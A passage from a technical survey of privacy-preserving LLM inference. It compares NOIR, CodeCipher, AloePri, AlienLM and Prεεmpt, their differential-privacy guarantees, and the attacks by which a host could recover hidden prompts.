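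NOIR is harder to break than a simple cipher because the host sees the vectors only after the encoder has mixed each token with those before it. The encoder is also secret once the client has fine-tuned it. Nguyen and colleagues tested two kinds of attack on the mapping.

In a frequency attack, the host matched the most common vectors with the most common tokens in public data. Out of 32,000 tokens, it recovered six: "Write", "a", "Python", "function", "to" and an end-of-turn marker. All six come from the template around every request. Matching sequences of three tokens recovered only "Write", "a" and "Python". With the template excluded, the attack recovered nothing from the prompts or programs.

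The researchers clustered the vectors by similarity, by position in the prompt, or by both, and compared the clusters with the MBPP training set. They used two 32-billion-parameter models at ε = 27. Clustering by position worked best, but it again found only five words from the template.

If two prompts start with the same file, their vectors are identical up to the point where the prompts differ, so the host can tell that the developer has sent the file again. Putting up to eight random characters at the start of each prompt stopped this leak without affecting performance. The encoder computes each token's vector from that token and everything before it, so a different beginning changes all the later vectors. A prefix of 20 characters noticeably reduced the quality of the code.

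These results are encouraging, but both tests were small. MBPP has fewer than a thousand short problems, and a company using a coding agent might send more text than that in a day. The host can keep everything it receives, so the longer the client uses one mapping, the more text the host can analyse. Changing the mapping regularly would limit this, but the client would have to fine-tune the model again each time. Nguyen's team see no need to change it because they regard averaging over many prompts as harmless post-processing, the same argument that fails for repeated tokens.

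NOIR acknowledges that stronger attacks may work. A host could train its own LoRA to cancel out the noise, or study the vectors across many prompts to infer what role each token plays, for instance identifying "function" from neighbours such as `def`. The paper suggests having the host prove that it trained the LoRA honestly, or training it inside secure hardware, but says these defences may not be cost-effective.

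A colluding employee, whom NOIR's threat model excludes, could do the most damage. Leaking the vocabulary, the numbering and the client's layers would expose every future prompt and any past prompts the host had stored. CodeCipher and AloePri face the same risk because they also rely on fixed secret mappings. Adding fresh noise to each prompt avoids this risk because there is no fixed mapping to steal.

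## CodeCipher and AloePri: secret token mappings that preserve the model's answers

CodeCipher and AloePri reuse one secret mapping for every prompt, as NOIR does with its random vocabulary. But they replace each token with another token, so the client can send the result as ordinary text and runs no part of the model when querying it. CodeCipher searches for replacements that still work with an unmodified model, while AloePri picks replacements at random and alters the model to match.

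### How CodeCipher finds its replacements

*CodeCipher* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2024) builds a table that gives every token in the vocabulary a replacement, which may be the token itself. In the paper's example, `def` becomes `ret`. The client replaces each token of its code using this table and sends the result.

The client builds the table on an open model, CodeLlama-7B, without changing the model's weights. It needs examples of the task, such as programs paired with their summaries, and a loss L that measures how badly the model does on them. For each example, the client does the following:

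1. It applies the current table to the code.
2. It computes how the loss would change if each token's embedding moved slightly, and moves the embedding in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. It snaps the moved vector to the nearest embedding of a real token and computes the next step from there.
4. After up to ten steps, it puts the replacement with the lowest loss in the table.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

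$$v_{t+1} = \Pi\big(v_t - \eta\,\nabla L(v_t)\big),$$

where v_t is the embedding at step t, η is the step size and Π snaps a vector to the nearest token. A point between two tokens may give a low loss, but the client can't send it as text. When the researchers took a single step and rounded afterwards, Pass@1 on code completion was between 39.0 and 43.9, depending on the step size, compared with 47.6 for the full method. To avoid scrambling the code too much, the client also stops updating the table once the code looks too unnatural to the model.

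The loss does not reward hiding text. The search picks replacements that help the model, so it changes tokens the model can do without, which may not be the ones the developer wants to hide. It also uses at most 32 examples and changes only tokens that appear in them. If no example contains any piece of `HERON_EXEMPT`, the prompt sent to the host still contains the name.

### What CodeCipher's tests measured

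The table compares CodeCipher with a method that consistently replaces variable and function names with meaningless ones. The last column gives the edit distance between the original code and CodeCipher's version.

| Task | Original code | CodeCipher | Renaming only | Text changed by CodeCipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing Python programs (Pass@1) | 50.60 | 47.56 | 42.68 | 9.4% |
| Summarising code (BLEU) | 21.00 | 20.58 | 20.47 | 10.4% |
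| Translating Java to Python (Pass@1) | 61.59 | 59.15 | 50.61 | 12.7% |

On HumanEval code completion, the model solved five fewer of the 164 problems with CodeCipher and 13 fewer with renaming. These were good results for 2024. The summarisation scores hardly distinguish the methods, since adding code that never runs scored 20.57.

The privacy results are much weaker. Yalan Lin and colleagues asked CodeLlama to restore 200 disguised pieces of code, and only 34 percent of the original tokens appeared in its answers. But the figure was almost the same (35 percent) for code disguised by adding dead code, which leaves the original program in place. The low figures therefore mostly reflect how bad CodeLlama was at the task. Its attempts to restore CodeCipher's output differed from the original by 43 percent, while the disguised code differed by only 10 percent, so a host would have done better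 to read the disguised code as it was.

None of the disguised programs compiled, which would stop a host from running the code directly but not from understanding it.

The host's answers are also in plain text, so when the client asks for a translation, the host ends up with a working Python version of the program the client tried to hide.

CodeCipher works with closed models. A token mapping built on CodeLlama also worked on GPT-3.5-turbo, which did slightly better on the disguised code than on the original. CodeCipher has no ε and no formal privacy guarantee.

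### AloePri: changing the model to fit the scrambled text

AloePri hides the answer as well as the prompt. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation*, a report from ByteDance and Nanjing University, describe a model that the client alters so that it reads and writes in a secret code. The client starts from the public weights of an open model and prepares its own version offline:

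1. It draws a random permutation of the vocabulary. `claims` might become `jump`, and `jump` might become `@`.
2. It adds Gaussian noise to the embedding table and to the output layer, which scores the possible next tokens. By default, the noise on the embeddings is as large as the typical variation in their values, and the noise on the output layer is a fifth as large.
3. It reorders both tables to match the permutation, so the model looks up the noisy embedding of `claims` when it reads `jump`.
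4. It multiplies the weights of every layer by secret matrices that cancel out during the calculation.
5. It shuffles the attention heads and other interchangeable parts of the model, then uploads the result to the host.

The cancelling works as follows. Suppose a layer normally multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. The client chooses matrices P and Q with PQ = I, the identity matrix, and another secret matrix P′ for the next layer. The host receives xP in place of x, and QWP′ in place of W, so it computes

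$$(xP)(QWP') = xWP'.$$

This is the right result, multiplied by a matrix that the next layer will cancel. The host never needs to see x itself.

For each prompt, the client only has to tokenize the text, replace each token using the permutation, and send the result. The host runs the altered model as usual and returns a scrambled answer, which the client translates back. In the insurance example, the host would see the function name, the test and the finished program only in scrambled form.

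The noise does little damage partly because the client draws it only once, as in NOIR, and partly because noise in thousands of dimensions moves a vector very little towards any particular neighbour.

Sending the scrambled tokens as text could cause errors, because the host tokenizes the text again and could merge two adjacent tokens, such as `re` and `turn`, into `return`. Sending token numbers instead would avoid this problem, which Yu Lin and colleagues do not discuss.

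### Accuracy and speed

HumanEval is the only code benchmark they used. The table gives the share of its problems each model solved. It also gives the share of tokens that an attacker recovered from prompts containing personal information by comparing the altered weights with the public ones.

| Model | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, AloePri | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus (671 billion parameters) | 94.51 | 95.12 | 4.8% |
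| Qwen3-32B | 98.78 | 96.95 | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.51 | 95.12 | 25.1% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 96.34 | 93.90 | 12.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 55.49 | 57.32 | 2.6% |

No model gained or lost more than four problems. NOIR's losses with CodeLlama were similarly small at ε = 13, but NOIR needed fine-tuning, which AloePri does not. AloePri should also work about as well on private code as on HumanEval, because the altered model keeps what it learned about rare tokens.

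The abstract reports an accuracy loss of 0 to 3.5 percent on DeepSeek. The largest drop was on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, where the score fell from 83.84 to 80.96. The abstract's figure of under 5 percent of tokens recovered also comes from DeepSeek. The same attack recovered a quarter of the tokens from Qwen3-14B, but it recovered under 3 percent of the personal details from every model.

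Yu Lin and colleagues also report that earlier methods lost over 30 percent of their accuracy while attackers recovered over half of the tokens. They set ε to 3 for SanText, 30 for RanText and 5 for DP-Forward, which adds noise inside the model. A fourth method, SGT, generates noise with a trained model and has no stated ε.

| Method, on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | General knowledge (MMLU) | Film reviews | Most tokens recovered by any attack |
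|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 81.95 | 97.25 | all |
| SanText | 51.07 | 81.31 | 63% |
| RanText | 37.77 | 87.50 | 57% |
| DP-Forward | not possible | 93.60 | 77% |
| SGT | 30.30 | 92.43 | 99% |
| AloePri | 80.61 | 97.13 | 14% |

The claim about accuracy holds for general knowledge but not for film reviews, where the losses were 4 to 16 points. The comparison does not include code, and RanText apparently ran without the step in which InferDPT rewrites the answer on the client's machine. The three values of ε are also not comparable with each other.

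AloePri barely slows the model down. DeepSeek took 19.6 milliseconds per token instead of 19.1 when answering one request at a time. On a 96-core machine without a graphics card, preparing the weights took about 9 minutes for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 8 hours for DeepSeek.

### Rényi-metric differential privacy

The guarantees described so far limit the odds factor for every possible output, however unlikely. Gaussian noise cannot meet such a limit. Suppose a client hides whether a number is 0 or 1 by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. If the result is y, the odds in favour of 1 change by a factor of e^(y − 1/2), which is about 12 at y = 3 and 13,000 at y = 10. Results as high as 10 almost never happen, but the factor has no upper limit. *Lower Bounds for Rényi Differential Privacy in a Black-Box Setting* (2022) notes that the Gaussian mechanism therefore does not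 satisfy ordinary differential privacy for any finite ε.

Rényi divergence uses an average instead of the worst case. For two output distributions P and Q and a number α greater than 1, it is

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

At α = 2, the value in AloePri's theorem, the Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the average odds factor in favour of the true input. A larger α gives more weight to rare, revealing outputs. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and two inputs a distance μ apart, *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) gives the divergence as αμ²/(2σ²). In the example above, this is 1 at α = 2, so the average odds factor is e, or about 2.7.

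The formula suits long vectors because it depends on the distance between the inputs and not on the number of dimensions. Losses from separate releases also add up. However, a limit on the average loss still allows an occasional output to reveal a lot.

Yu Lin and colleagues combine this measure with the distance term from metric differential privacy. A mechanism M satisfies Rényi-metric differential privacy if, for every two inputs x and x′,

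$$D_\alpha\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(x')\big) \le \varepsilon\, d(x,x').$$

### What AloePri's theorem covers

Here d is the smallest number of swaps between vocabulary entries that turns one prompt into the other, not the distance between embeddings. Swapping `price` with `cost` throughout a prompt counts as one swap, and so does swapping `price` with `while`. Renaming a variable that appears ten times also counts as one swap, but as ten changes under word-by-word noise.

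As with NOIR, the guarantee does not cover whether a prompt repeats a token. No series of swaps turns `claim claim` into `claim refund`, so the distance between these prompts is infinite.

The theorem also assumes that the client randomly replaces some tokens before applying the secret permutation, using an exponential mechanism with privacy parameter ε₁. The combined guarantee is

$$\varepsilon = \begin{cases}\varepsilon_1 - \dfrac{\varepsilon_1^2}{4(n-1)\varepsilon_2} & \text{if } \varepsilon_1 \le 2(n-1)\varepsilon_2,\\[2ex] (n-1)\,\varepsilon_2 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

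where n is the size of the vocabulary and ε₂ limits how much the altered weights reveal about the permutation. Yu Lin and colleagues conclude that AloePri always improves on the token replacement alone.

The size of ε₂ undermines that conclusion. It depends on how large the noise is relative to the largest singular values of the embedding table, which measure how far the table stretches a vector in its strongest directions. When the noise is as large as the typical variation in the table, ε₂ is at least 2π²n for a vocabulary of n tokens, or about 3 million for 151,000 tokens.

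The proof splits the swaps between the two sources of privacy. Assigning one swap to the secret permutation reduces the privacy loss by ε₁ but adds ε₂. If ε₁ is 10 and ε₂ is 3 million, it is best to assign none, which leaves ε = ε₁ and no improvement. The formula shows a small improvement, less than one ten-billionth here, because it allows a fractional number of swaps.

The experimental settings do not mention any token replacement. Without it, the second line of the formula applies, and ε is at least 450 billion per swap. Because ε is only an upper limit on leakage, the real leakage may be far smaller, but the theorem gives a client no useful assurance. AloePri's protection depends on how hard the permutation is to recover.

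### Recovering the permutation from the weights

Huang, Hong and Wei (2026) point out in *DeepInvert* that if only the vocabulary is scrambled, a host can often identify the tokens by matching the reordered embeddings with the public ones. AloePri's secret matrices prevent this direct comparison, but the host has all the altered weights and can multiply neighbouring ones together, which cancels the matrices. The result is a noisy version of a product the host can compute from the public model, with its rows and columns in a different order. Sorting the numbers within each row removes the effect of the column order, and the host can then match the rows.

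The noise is therefore the main obstacle to this attack. With half the default noise on the embeddings, the attack recovered over 30 percent of tokens from Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 13.5 percent at the default setting.

The host could also study the altered model's behavior by entering one scrambled token at a time, sorting the next-token probabilities, and looking for a similar list from the public model. Sorting removes the effect of the permutation here too. The better AloePri preserves the model's answers, the more closely these lists should match. The published tests do not include this attack, so it is unclear whether the noise would stop it.

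A defence can also look strong until someone designs a better attack. The best earlier attack on ObfusLM, which scrambles the vocabulary and mixes the embeddings of similar tokens, recovered 26.2 percent of the tokens. Huang and colleagues recovered 73.5 percent with their attack, although ObfusLM's nominal ε was only 0.1. They did not test AloePri.

### Token frequencies and repeated patterns

AloePri's fixed mapping is vulnerable to the same kind of frequency attack as NOIR's. Yu Lin and colleagues tested such an attack on Chinese medical questions. The table shows how often the right token was among the attacker's best 10 or 100 guesses.

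| Text available to the attacker | Among the best 10 | Among the best 100 |
|---|---|---|
| General Chinese text | 0.14% | 1.01% |
| Other medical conversations | 0.43% | 3.83% |
| Another part of the same dataset | 3.19% | 16.51% |

A model trained to decipher whole passages did no better, and its output was unreadable. But recovery rose sharply as the attacker's text became more like the client's, and code is more predictable than medical questions. NOIR's frequency tests used code, but NOIR's encoder mixes the tokens together before the host sees them, whereas with AloePri the host sees every repetition.

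The host could use those repetitions to identify a file even if its tokens are common. It can number the tokens of any text in order of first appearance. In the insurance prompt, the list `[7012, 7055, 7055, 7090]` has the pattern 1, 2, 2, 3 both before and after scrambling, if each number is one token. Four tokens are too few to identify a file, but a pattern several hundred tokens long is probably unique. If a developer pastes in a file from a public library, the host could find the file by its pattern and read off the replacement for every token in it. The host could then read common words such as `return`, `claim` and `first` in every other prompt that uses the same mapping. None of the published tests of AloePri include this attack.

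Related systems have the same weakness. Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy from Symmetry*, hide embeddings by rotating them with a secret matrix. They warn that the host can still see repeated tokens, and that stronger attacks may be possible if the key is reused or the host knows some of the original text. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) demonstrates an attack on KV-Cloak, which reuses its secret matrices across inputs to protect the data a model stores while processing a prompt.

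A client can change AloePri's permutation much more easily than NOIR's vocabulary, because the change requires no retraining. However, a single public file could still reveal much of the current permutation.

### Who can use it

The client needs a copy of the model's weights, which rules out closed models unless the owner cooperates. Yu Lin and colleagues suggest that the owner could send encrypted weights for the client to alter without seeing them, or that the client could alter the weights inside secure hardware, but they have not tested either option.

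Even with an open model, the host has to load a separate copy for every client, because each copy works with only one permutation. DeepSeek's weights take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each. Hosts normally save money by serving many customers from one copy, and the speed tests do not account for losing those savings. AloePri therefore makes most sense for a company large enough to rent its own servers.

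*AlienLM* (Kim and Kang, 2026) avoids the need for the model's weights. The client scrambles the vocabulary, then uses the provider's ordinary fine-tuning service to train the model on about 450,000 examples translated into the scrambled vocabulary. Four open models, tested as stand-ins for closed ones, kept 82 to 87 percent of their average scores on general tests. Llama 3 8B scored 47.6 on HumanEval and 27.3 on MBPP, but there are no scores for the unprotected model from the same test to compare them with.

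AlienLM prefers replacements with similar meanings because they make the mapping easier to learn. "Please rotate the AWS access key" became "Bitte Rotation a Laws accessibility keyValue", and the original is not hard to guess from that. The fine-tuning examples also came from a public dataset, so the provider could try to match the scrambled versions with the originals.

Kim and Kang tested a leak of 1,000 pairs of original and scrambled texts. Attackers could infer almost nothing about tokens that weren't in the pairs. But the pairs covered about 20,000 different tokens, and anyone who had the pairs could read any text the client wrote with those tokens.

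## Prεεmpt: adding noise only to sensitive values

Prεεmpt changes only the items in a prompt that are sensitive in themselves, such as a card number or a salary, and sends the rest as the client wrote it. AloePri, by contrast, scrambles every token, and word-by-word noise can change any token. Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues described Prεεmpt in *Prϵϵmpt*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026. The altered prompt is still ordinary text, so the system works with closed models.

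### Encrypting some items and adding noise to others

A small language model on the client's machine, the detector, first finds the sensitive items and labels each with a type. The label depends on context, because 53 is an age in "My age is 53 years" and a street number in "I stay at 53 Broadway Street". The client then chooses between two treatments:

- **Encryption**, if the answer depends only on the item's format. This covers names, card numbers, phone numbers and IP addresses.
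- **Noise**, if the answer depends on the value itself, as with ages, salaries and medical measurements.

The choice also depends on the task. The exact sum of money in a sentence hardly affects its translation, so the client can encrypt it.

Format-preserving encryption turns a value into another value of the same format. In effect, a secret key selects one way of shuffling all the possible values, such as all nine-digit numbers. The social security number 055-46-6168 might become 569-83-4469. For names, the client keeps a list of 1,000 first names and 1,000 last names, so each full name has a six-digit number. It encrypts that number to get the number of a different name.

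The same value always gets the same replacement under one key. The client decrypts the replacements in the model's answer, so it doesn't need to store a table of what it changed. The client cannot undo the noise, so noisy values stay in the answer.

Keeping the format of sensitive values helps the model answer correctly. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 31 questions about customer orders. It answered all of them correctly with format-preserving encryption, 24 when the replacements had the wrong length, and 22 when ordinary encryption turned the items into random strings.

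The encryption has no ε, and its strength depends on the cipher. The released software uses a cipher called FF3, which NIST, the US standards agency, dropped from its draft standard in February 2025 (*Methods for Format-Preserving Encryption*, 2025). *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes a tool for removing identifying details from clinical notes, cites practical attacks that recover messages encrypted with FF3. That tool still uses FF3 but pads short identifiers so that they always have at least a million possible values. Prεεmpt also encrypts five-digit ZIP codes, which have only 100,000 possible values.

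### A salary at two noise settings

For a number x and a range of possible outputs from 1 to k, the client draws the output y with probability

$$\Pr[M(x)=y] = \frac{e^{-\varepsilon |x-y|/2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-\varepsilon |x-j|/2}}.$$

This is SanText's formula, but it uses the difference between two numbers instead of the distance between two embeddings. Suppose the client wants to hide a salary of $62,000, which it writes as 62 (in thousands of dollars), and allows outputs from 1 to 200.

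| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Salary comes out unchanged | 24% | 3% |
| Output within $5,000 of the salary | 94% | 25% |
| Average change | $1,900 | $18,500 |
| Largest odds factor, $62,000 against $63,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Largest odds factor, $62,000 against $82,000 | 485 million | 7.4 |
| Largest odds factor, $62,000 against $162,000 | over 10⁴³ | 22,000 |

At ε = 0.1, a host that initially considers $62,000 and $82,000 equally likely can become at most 88 percent sure of either, but it can still tell $62,000 from $162,000. At ε = 1, the guarantee covers only differences of a few thousand dollars.

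The actual odds factors are usually smaller. The factor of one half allows for changes in the denominator, but the denominator barely changes except near the ends of the range. At ε = 0.1, the factor between $62,000 and $82,000 is therefore about 2.7 rather than 7.4.

The noise produces nearby salaries because at most two salaries lie at any given distance from $62,000, one above and one below, and the closest are only one step away. At ε = 1, the output is a different salary within $5,000 of the original about 69 percent of the time. Words in an embedding table have no such close neighbours, so SanText rarely returns a similar word.

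The client chooses ε by dividing an ordinary privacy budget by the largest difference it wants to hide. A budget of 2 for salaries up to 20 steps apart gives the ε of 0.1 in the table. If a prompt contains several values, they share the budget. With a total ε of 1, four values get 0.25 each, which raises the average change in the salary from $1,900 to about $8,000.

The client can use less privacy budget by stating how the values are related. In a longer 2025 version of the paper, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a prompt with a monthly salary of $5,000, a yearly salary of $60,000, deductions of $10,000 and a taxable income of $50,000. The client adds noise only to the monthly salary and the deductions, which become $5,200 and $9,800. It then calculates a yearly salary of $62,400 and a taxable income of $52,600 from them. The amounts stay consistent, and the two calculated amounts use no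 extra privacy budget because they are post-processing.

### How good the answers were

The experiments included only one earlier method, Papillon, in which a local model rewrites the request without the personal details. The table gives BLEU scores for single sentences that GPT-4o translated from English. The client added noise to ages at ε = 1 and encrypted names and amounts of money.

| Translation | Sensitive item | Original prompt | Prεεmpt | Papillon |
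|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Names | 0.287 | 0.278 | 0.175 |
| German | Ages | 0.243 | 0.231 | 0.135 |
| German | Money | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.153 |
| French | Names | 0.432 | 0.419 | 0.290 |
| French | Ages | 0.480 | 0.479 | 0.409 |
| French | Money | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.299 |

Prεεmpt's losses are small, but a sentence translates almost the same way whatever age or name it contains. Papillon sometimes changed the task. For example, it turned a request to translate a sentence about the execution of a 16-year-old in Iran into a request for information about international law.

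In retrieval-augmented answering, the client looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. With Prεεmpt, the model answered every question correctly in two small tests, one on the customer orders and one on 20 comparisons, such as which of two credit cards had the higher balance. Noise changes the result of such a comparison only when the two balances are close. GPT-4 wrote the questions for both tests.

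To test long documents, the researchers encrypted character names in book and film summaries averaging 534 words, then asked GPT-4o about the plot. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, Prεεmpt's answers scored 0.934 against answers based on the original text, compared with 0.854 for Papillon. Prεεmpt's score fell to 0.523 when the client did not decrypt the names, and irrelevant answers scored about 0.15.

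The last test was the hardest because the answers depended on the hidden numbers. GPT-4o answered series of questions about financial reports after the client had added noise to every number in them except the years. The median error was 40 percent at ε = 0.1, 7.8 percent at 0.5, 4.1 percent at 1, 2.4 percent at 2, and zero without noise. An error of 4 percent may be acceptable in a summary of a company's finances, but a unit test that expects an exact number would fail.

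### What the detector misses and what the context reveals

Anything the detector misses goes to the host unchanged. In the translation tests it found 97 percent of the sensitive values, compared with 71 percent for Papillon. In the long documents it found 92 percent of the names. These summaries had about eight names each, so it missed roughly two names for every three summaries. Unusual names such as "Co-tan" were a common cause of misses. With Llama-3 as the detector, 15.4 percent of the values in the translation tests reached the host unprotected.

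Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reply that the detector is a separate component, and that Prεεmpt will improve as detectors do. They also extend their privacy theorem to detector errors by assuming that the host already knows the missed items. This fairly describes the protection of the other items, but the extended theorem offers no protection to a client whose password the detector missed.

The theorem itself is also too weak to be useful. It limits the host's advantage, which measures how well it can tell two prompts apart on a scale from 0 to 1, to e^(εl) plus a negligible term, where l is the largest difference between two hidden values. But e^(εl) is never below 1, so the limit would hold even if the client sent everything unchanged. The metric guarantee for each noisy value still holds, and gives a better limit of

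$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon l}-1}{e^{\varepsilon l}+1}$$

for a single value. For salaries of $62,000 and $82,000 at ε = 0.1, this is 0.76.

The surrounding text can also reveal a hidden value. If a prompt hides a nurse's salary but names the hospital and the pay grade, the host may look the salary up. A host that recognises a film from its plot can fill in the hidden names. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues put this kind of leak outside the system's scope. Their example is "My neighbor is in an abusive marriage", which is sensitive even though no single word in it is. Sharing the privacy budget between values limits what related noisy values reveal together, but it does not hide the surrounding text.

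### Repeated prompts about the same numbers

Prεεmpt adds new noise for every prompt, which leaves it open to the repeated-request attack that Anshumaan and colleagues tested. In *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much a host can gain from this attack. Because real firms' costs are secret, they invented 300 small firms, with profit margins based on public statistics. Each of 60 test firms asked 16 questions about its prices and costs. The simulated host knew how Prεεmpt disguises values, had typical prices and margins for each sector, and could tell which prompts came from the same firm.

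They tested four ways of disguising the amounts. Two multiply the amounts by secret factors, and a third replaces numbers with random ones in the same order. The fourth is the part of Prεεmpt's released software that handles money. The table shows how often the host estimated a profit margin to within 5 percentage points or a unit cost to within 10 percent.

| Disguise, new secret for each prompt | Target | After 1 prompt | After 16 prompts |
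|---|---|---|---|
| One factor for all amounts | Unit cost | 27.8% | 68.9% |
| A separate factor for each amount | Unit cost | 18.9% | 57.2% |
| Random numbers in the same order | Margin | 25.0% | 59.4% |
| Prεεmpt, ε = 2 | Margin | 18.9% | 51.1% |

A host that ignored the numbers and guessed from the sector would get 20 percent of margins and 15 percent of unit costs right. Prεεmpt therefore seems to hide margins completely after one prompt. Sixteen prompts raised the host's success on margins by 32 points at ε = 2, 17 points at ε = 1 and 8 points at ε = 0.5. The gain at ε = 0.5 disappeared in some variations, for example when prices drifted by 1 percent between prompts.

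Reusing a secret largely prevented the growth. With the order-preserving disguise, the strongest attack that could handle both cases gained 30 points on margins when the client drew a new secret each time, but less than one point when it reused the old one, because the host then saw the same numbers again instead of another independent view. Reuse does not help when the disguise leaks in the first prompt. Multiplying all amounts by a single factor, for example, reveals every margin immediately because the ratio of cost to price stays the same.

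Li and colleagues also found a fault in the released software, because it picks the range of possible outputs by looking at the private value. An amount of $99 can come out as $2, but $100 cannot come out below $100. An output of $2 therefore rules out every amount from $100 up, so no finite ε can hold for the pair $99 and $100. The highest range ends at $10,000, so by these rules the salary of $62,000 would always come out below $10,000. The formula with a fixed range does not have this fault.

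They suggest fixing the range in advance and, like Anshumaan and colleagues, storing one noisy copy of each value for later prompts, but have not tested either remedy. Storing copies conflicts with Prεεmpt's aim of keeping no record of past prompts. A client could avoid this by deriving the noise from its secret key and the value, so that the same salary always gets the same noise.

The firms are synthetic, and assuming that the host knows which number belongs to which product makes the attack easier. But a coding agent may repeat the same number far more than 16 times.

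### What carries over to code

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues did not test Prεεmpt on code, but parts of it should transfer well. A program that connects to a database works the same way whatever the password is, so the client can encrypt passwords, access keys and account numbers and restore them in the answer. But the encryption has to preserve the whole format. In one of the paper's examples, the IP address 76.217.83.75 becomes 97.381.64.35, which is invalid because each part can be at most 255.

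Encryption also suits the test in the insurance prompt, because all three copies of 7055 get the same replacement and the expected answer still matches. It would break other tests, such as one that expects 100 and 250 to add up to 350, because the client would send three unrelated numbers and the example would contradict the request.

Some constants must stay unchanged. Port 443 is the standard port for secure web traffic, and a model given a different number may write the wrong kind of connection. The client therefore has to distinguish secret numbers from conventional ones.

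The detector that Roy Chowdhury and colleagues trained finds personal details such as names, phone numbers and passwords, so it would probably miss internal names like `HERON_EXEMPT`. Those need a different detector, which is easier to build for code than for prose because a parser can list every identifier in a pasted file. The client can then replace each identifier consistently, and neutral placeholders did little harm to code completion in tests by Shen and colleagues.

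Prεεmpt leaves the logic of the request visible. Even with every name and number masked, the insurance prompt shows that the user wants the first policy number that appears twice in a nightly feed, skipping any on an exemption list. A company that pastes in its pricing algorithm with the constants hidden still reveals the algorithm's inputs, the order of its rules, and its exceptions. Prεεmpt's guarantee does not protect any of this, because it applies only to prompts that are identical apart from the sensitive items.

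## How the noise parameter is chosen

With Prεεmpt, a client can calculate ε from the differences it wants to hide, such as salary differences of up to $20,000. Words have no such rule, because distances between embeddings are meaningful only within one embedding table. A larger ε therefore doesn't always mean weaker protection when the tables differ. At ε = 3, DP-SPD sent 99.9 percent of tokens unchanged, while Carpentier and colleagues, using Llama-3's embeddings, found that 99.9 percent of tokens changed at every ε up to 250.

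### Why the same ε means different things

In metric differential privacy, ε multiplies a distance. If a developer doubled every number in an embedding table, the words would keep the same relationships, but all the distances would double. `price` and `cost`, which were 0.5 apart, would be 1 apart, and at ε = 2 the host's odds between them could shift by a factor of 7.4 instead of 2.7. The client would have to halve ε to keep the same protection.

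The effect of ε also depends on the number of dimensions, n. At the same ε, the noise vector is about 14 times as long in 4,096 dimensions as in 300. But the component of the noise towards a given neighbour has a standard deviation of √(n+1)/ε, so it is less than 4 times as large. Neighbours also tend to be further apart in larger embedding tables.

A fairer comparison is the ε at which a word stays closer to its original position than to its nearest neighbour 95 percent of the time. If t is half the distance to that neighbour, this is

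$$\varepsilon_{95} = \frac{1.645\,\sqrt{n+1}}{t}.$$

With the average distances that Asghar and colleagues measured, ε₉₅ is about 9 for 50-dimensional GloVe, 10 for 300-dimensional GloVe, 19 for fastText and 37 for Word2Vec. The last three all use 300 numbers per word, so the difference between them comes only from how widely the words are spaced. It is easy to make a mistake when converting between scales, and such a mistake probably gave the baselines in the NOIR test about 40 times too much noise.

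The table lists the values used in published tests of the main systems.

| System or test | ε | What ε multiplies | Size of the noise vector | What one ε covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, Feyisetan and colleagues | 12–52 | Distance between GloVe vectors | 300 | One word |
| Laplace noise, Qu and colleagues | 75–175 | Distance between BERT vectors | 768 | One token |
| Laplace noise, Carpentier and colleagues | 1–250 | Distance between BART vectors | 1,024 | One token |
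| Laplace noise, Carpentier and colleagues | 1–2,000 | Distance between Llama-3 vectors | 4,096 | One token |
| Hyperbolic noise | 0.125–8 | Hyperbolic distance | 100 | One word |
| Split-and-Denoise | 0.001–500 | Distance between the model's vectors | 768 for BERT Base | One token |
| SanText | 1–6 | Distance between word vectors | No noise vector | One word |
| CusText | 1–20 | Nothing | No noise vector | One word, within its group |
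| RanText | 1–20 | Nothing | Noise only sets the list | One token, for a given list |
| Cape | 1–20 | Nothing | No noise vector | The choice of bucket for one token |
| NOIR | 1–27 | Nothing | 4,096 values share one ε | One token's embedding |
| Character-level method | 4.5–7 | Nothing | No noise vector | One character |
| Prεεmpt | 0.1–2 | Difference between two numbers | No noise vector | The numbers in one prompt, which share it |

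### How the budget grows with the prompt

Most of these values cover one word or token, but the host receives a whole prompt. In *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and colleagues (2025) added up the per-word budgets for three datasets. At ε = 3 per word, the total was 231 for the average Enron email (77 words) and 914 for the average post on a mental health forum (305 words).

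They then reversed the calculation, giving every text in a dataset the same total and dividing it by the number of words, so that all the texts had the same formal guarantee. With a total of 231, a 20-word email gets 11.6 per word and a 300-word email gets 0.77. At these values, SanText leaves nearly every word of the short email unchanged, which exposes it, and changes nearly every word of the long one, which ruins it.

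The total ε across a prompt matters for a secret such as a pricing rule spread over 40 lines, but not for a codename that occurs once. At the same ε per token, the total for a 2,000-token file is 33 times that for a 60-token request. The guarantee also applies only between prompts of the same length, so the host always learns how long the original was. Because of this restriction, as Carpentier and colleagues point out, a client can't simply delete words that are missing from the embedding table.

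### Counting unchanged words

Feyisetan and colleagues suggested choosing ε by testing the mechanism on individual words. The client runs it 1,000 times on each word and records how often the word comes back unchanged and how many different words come out. If a word rarely comes back unchanged and has many possible replacements, its author can plausibly deny having written it.

The counts are easy to produce and don't depend on the scale of the embeddings, but they don't measure the quality of the replacements. In the test by Qu and colleagues, "emotions" was rarely left unchanged and had hundreds of replacements. Both counts look excellent for privacy, but random output would also score well on them.

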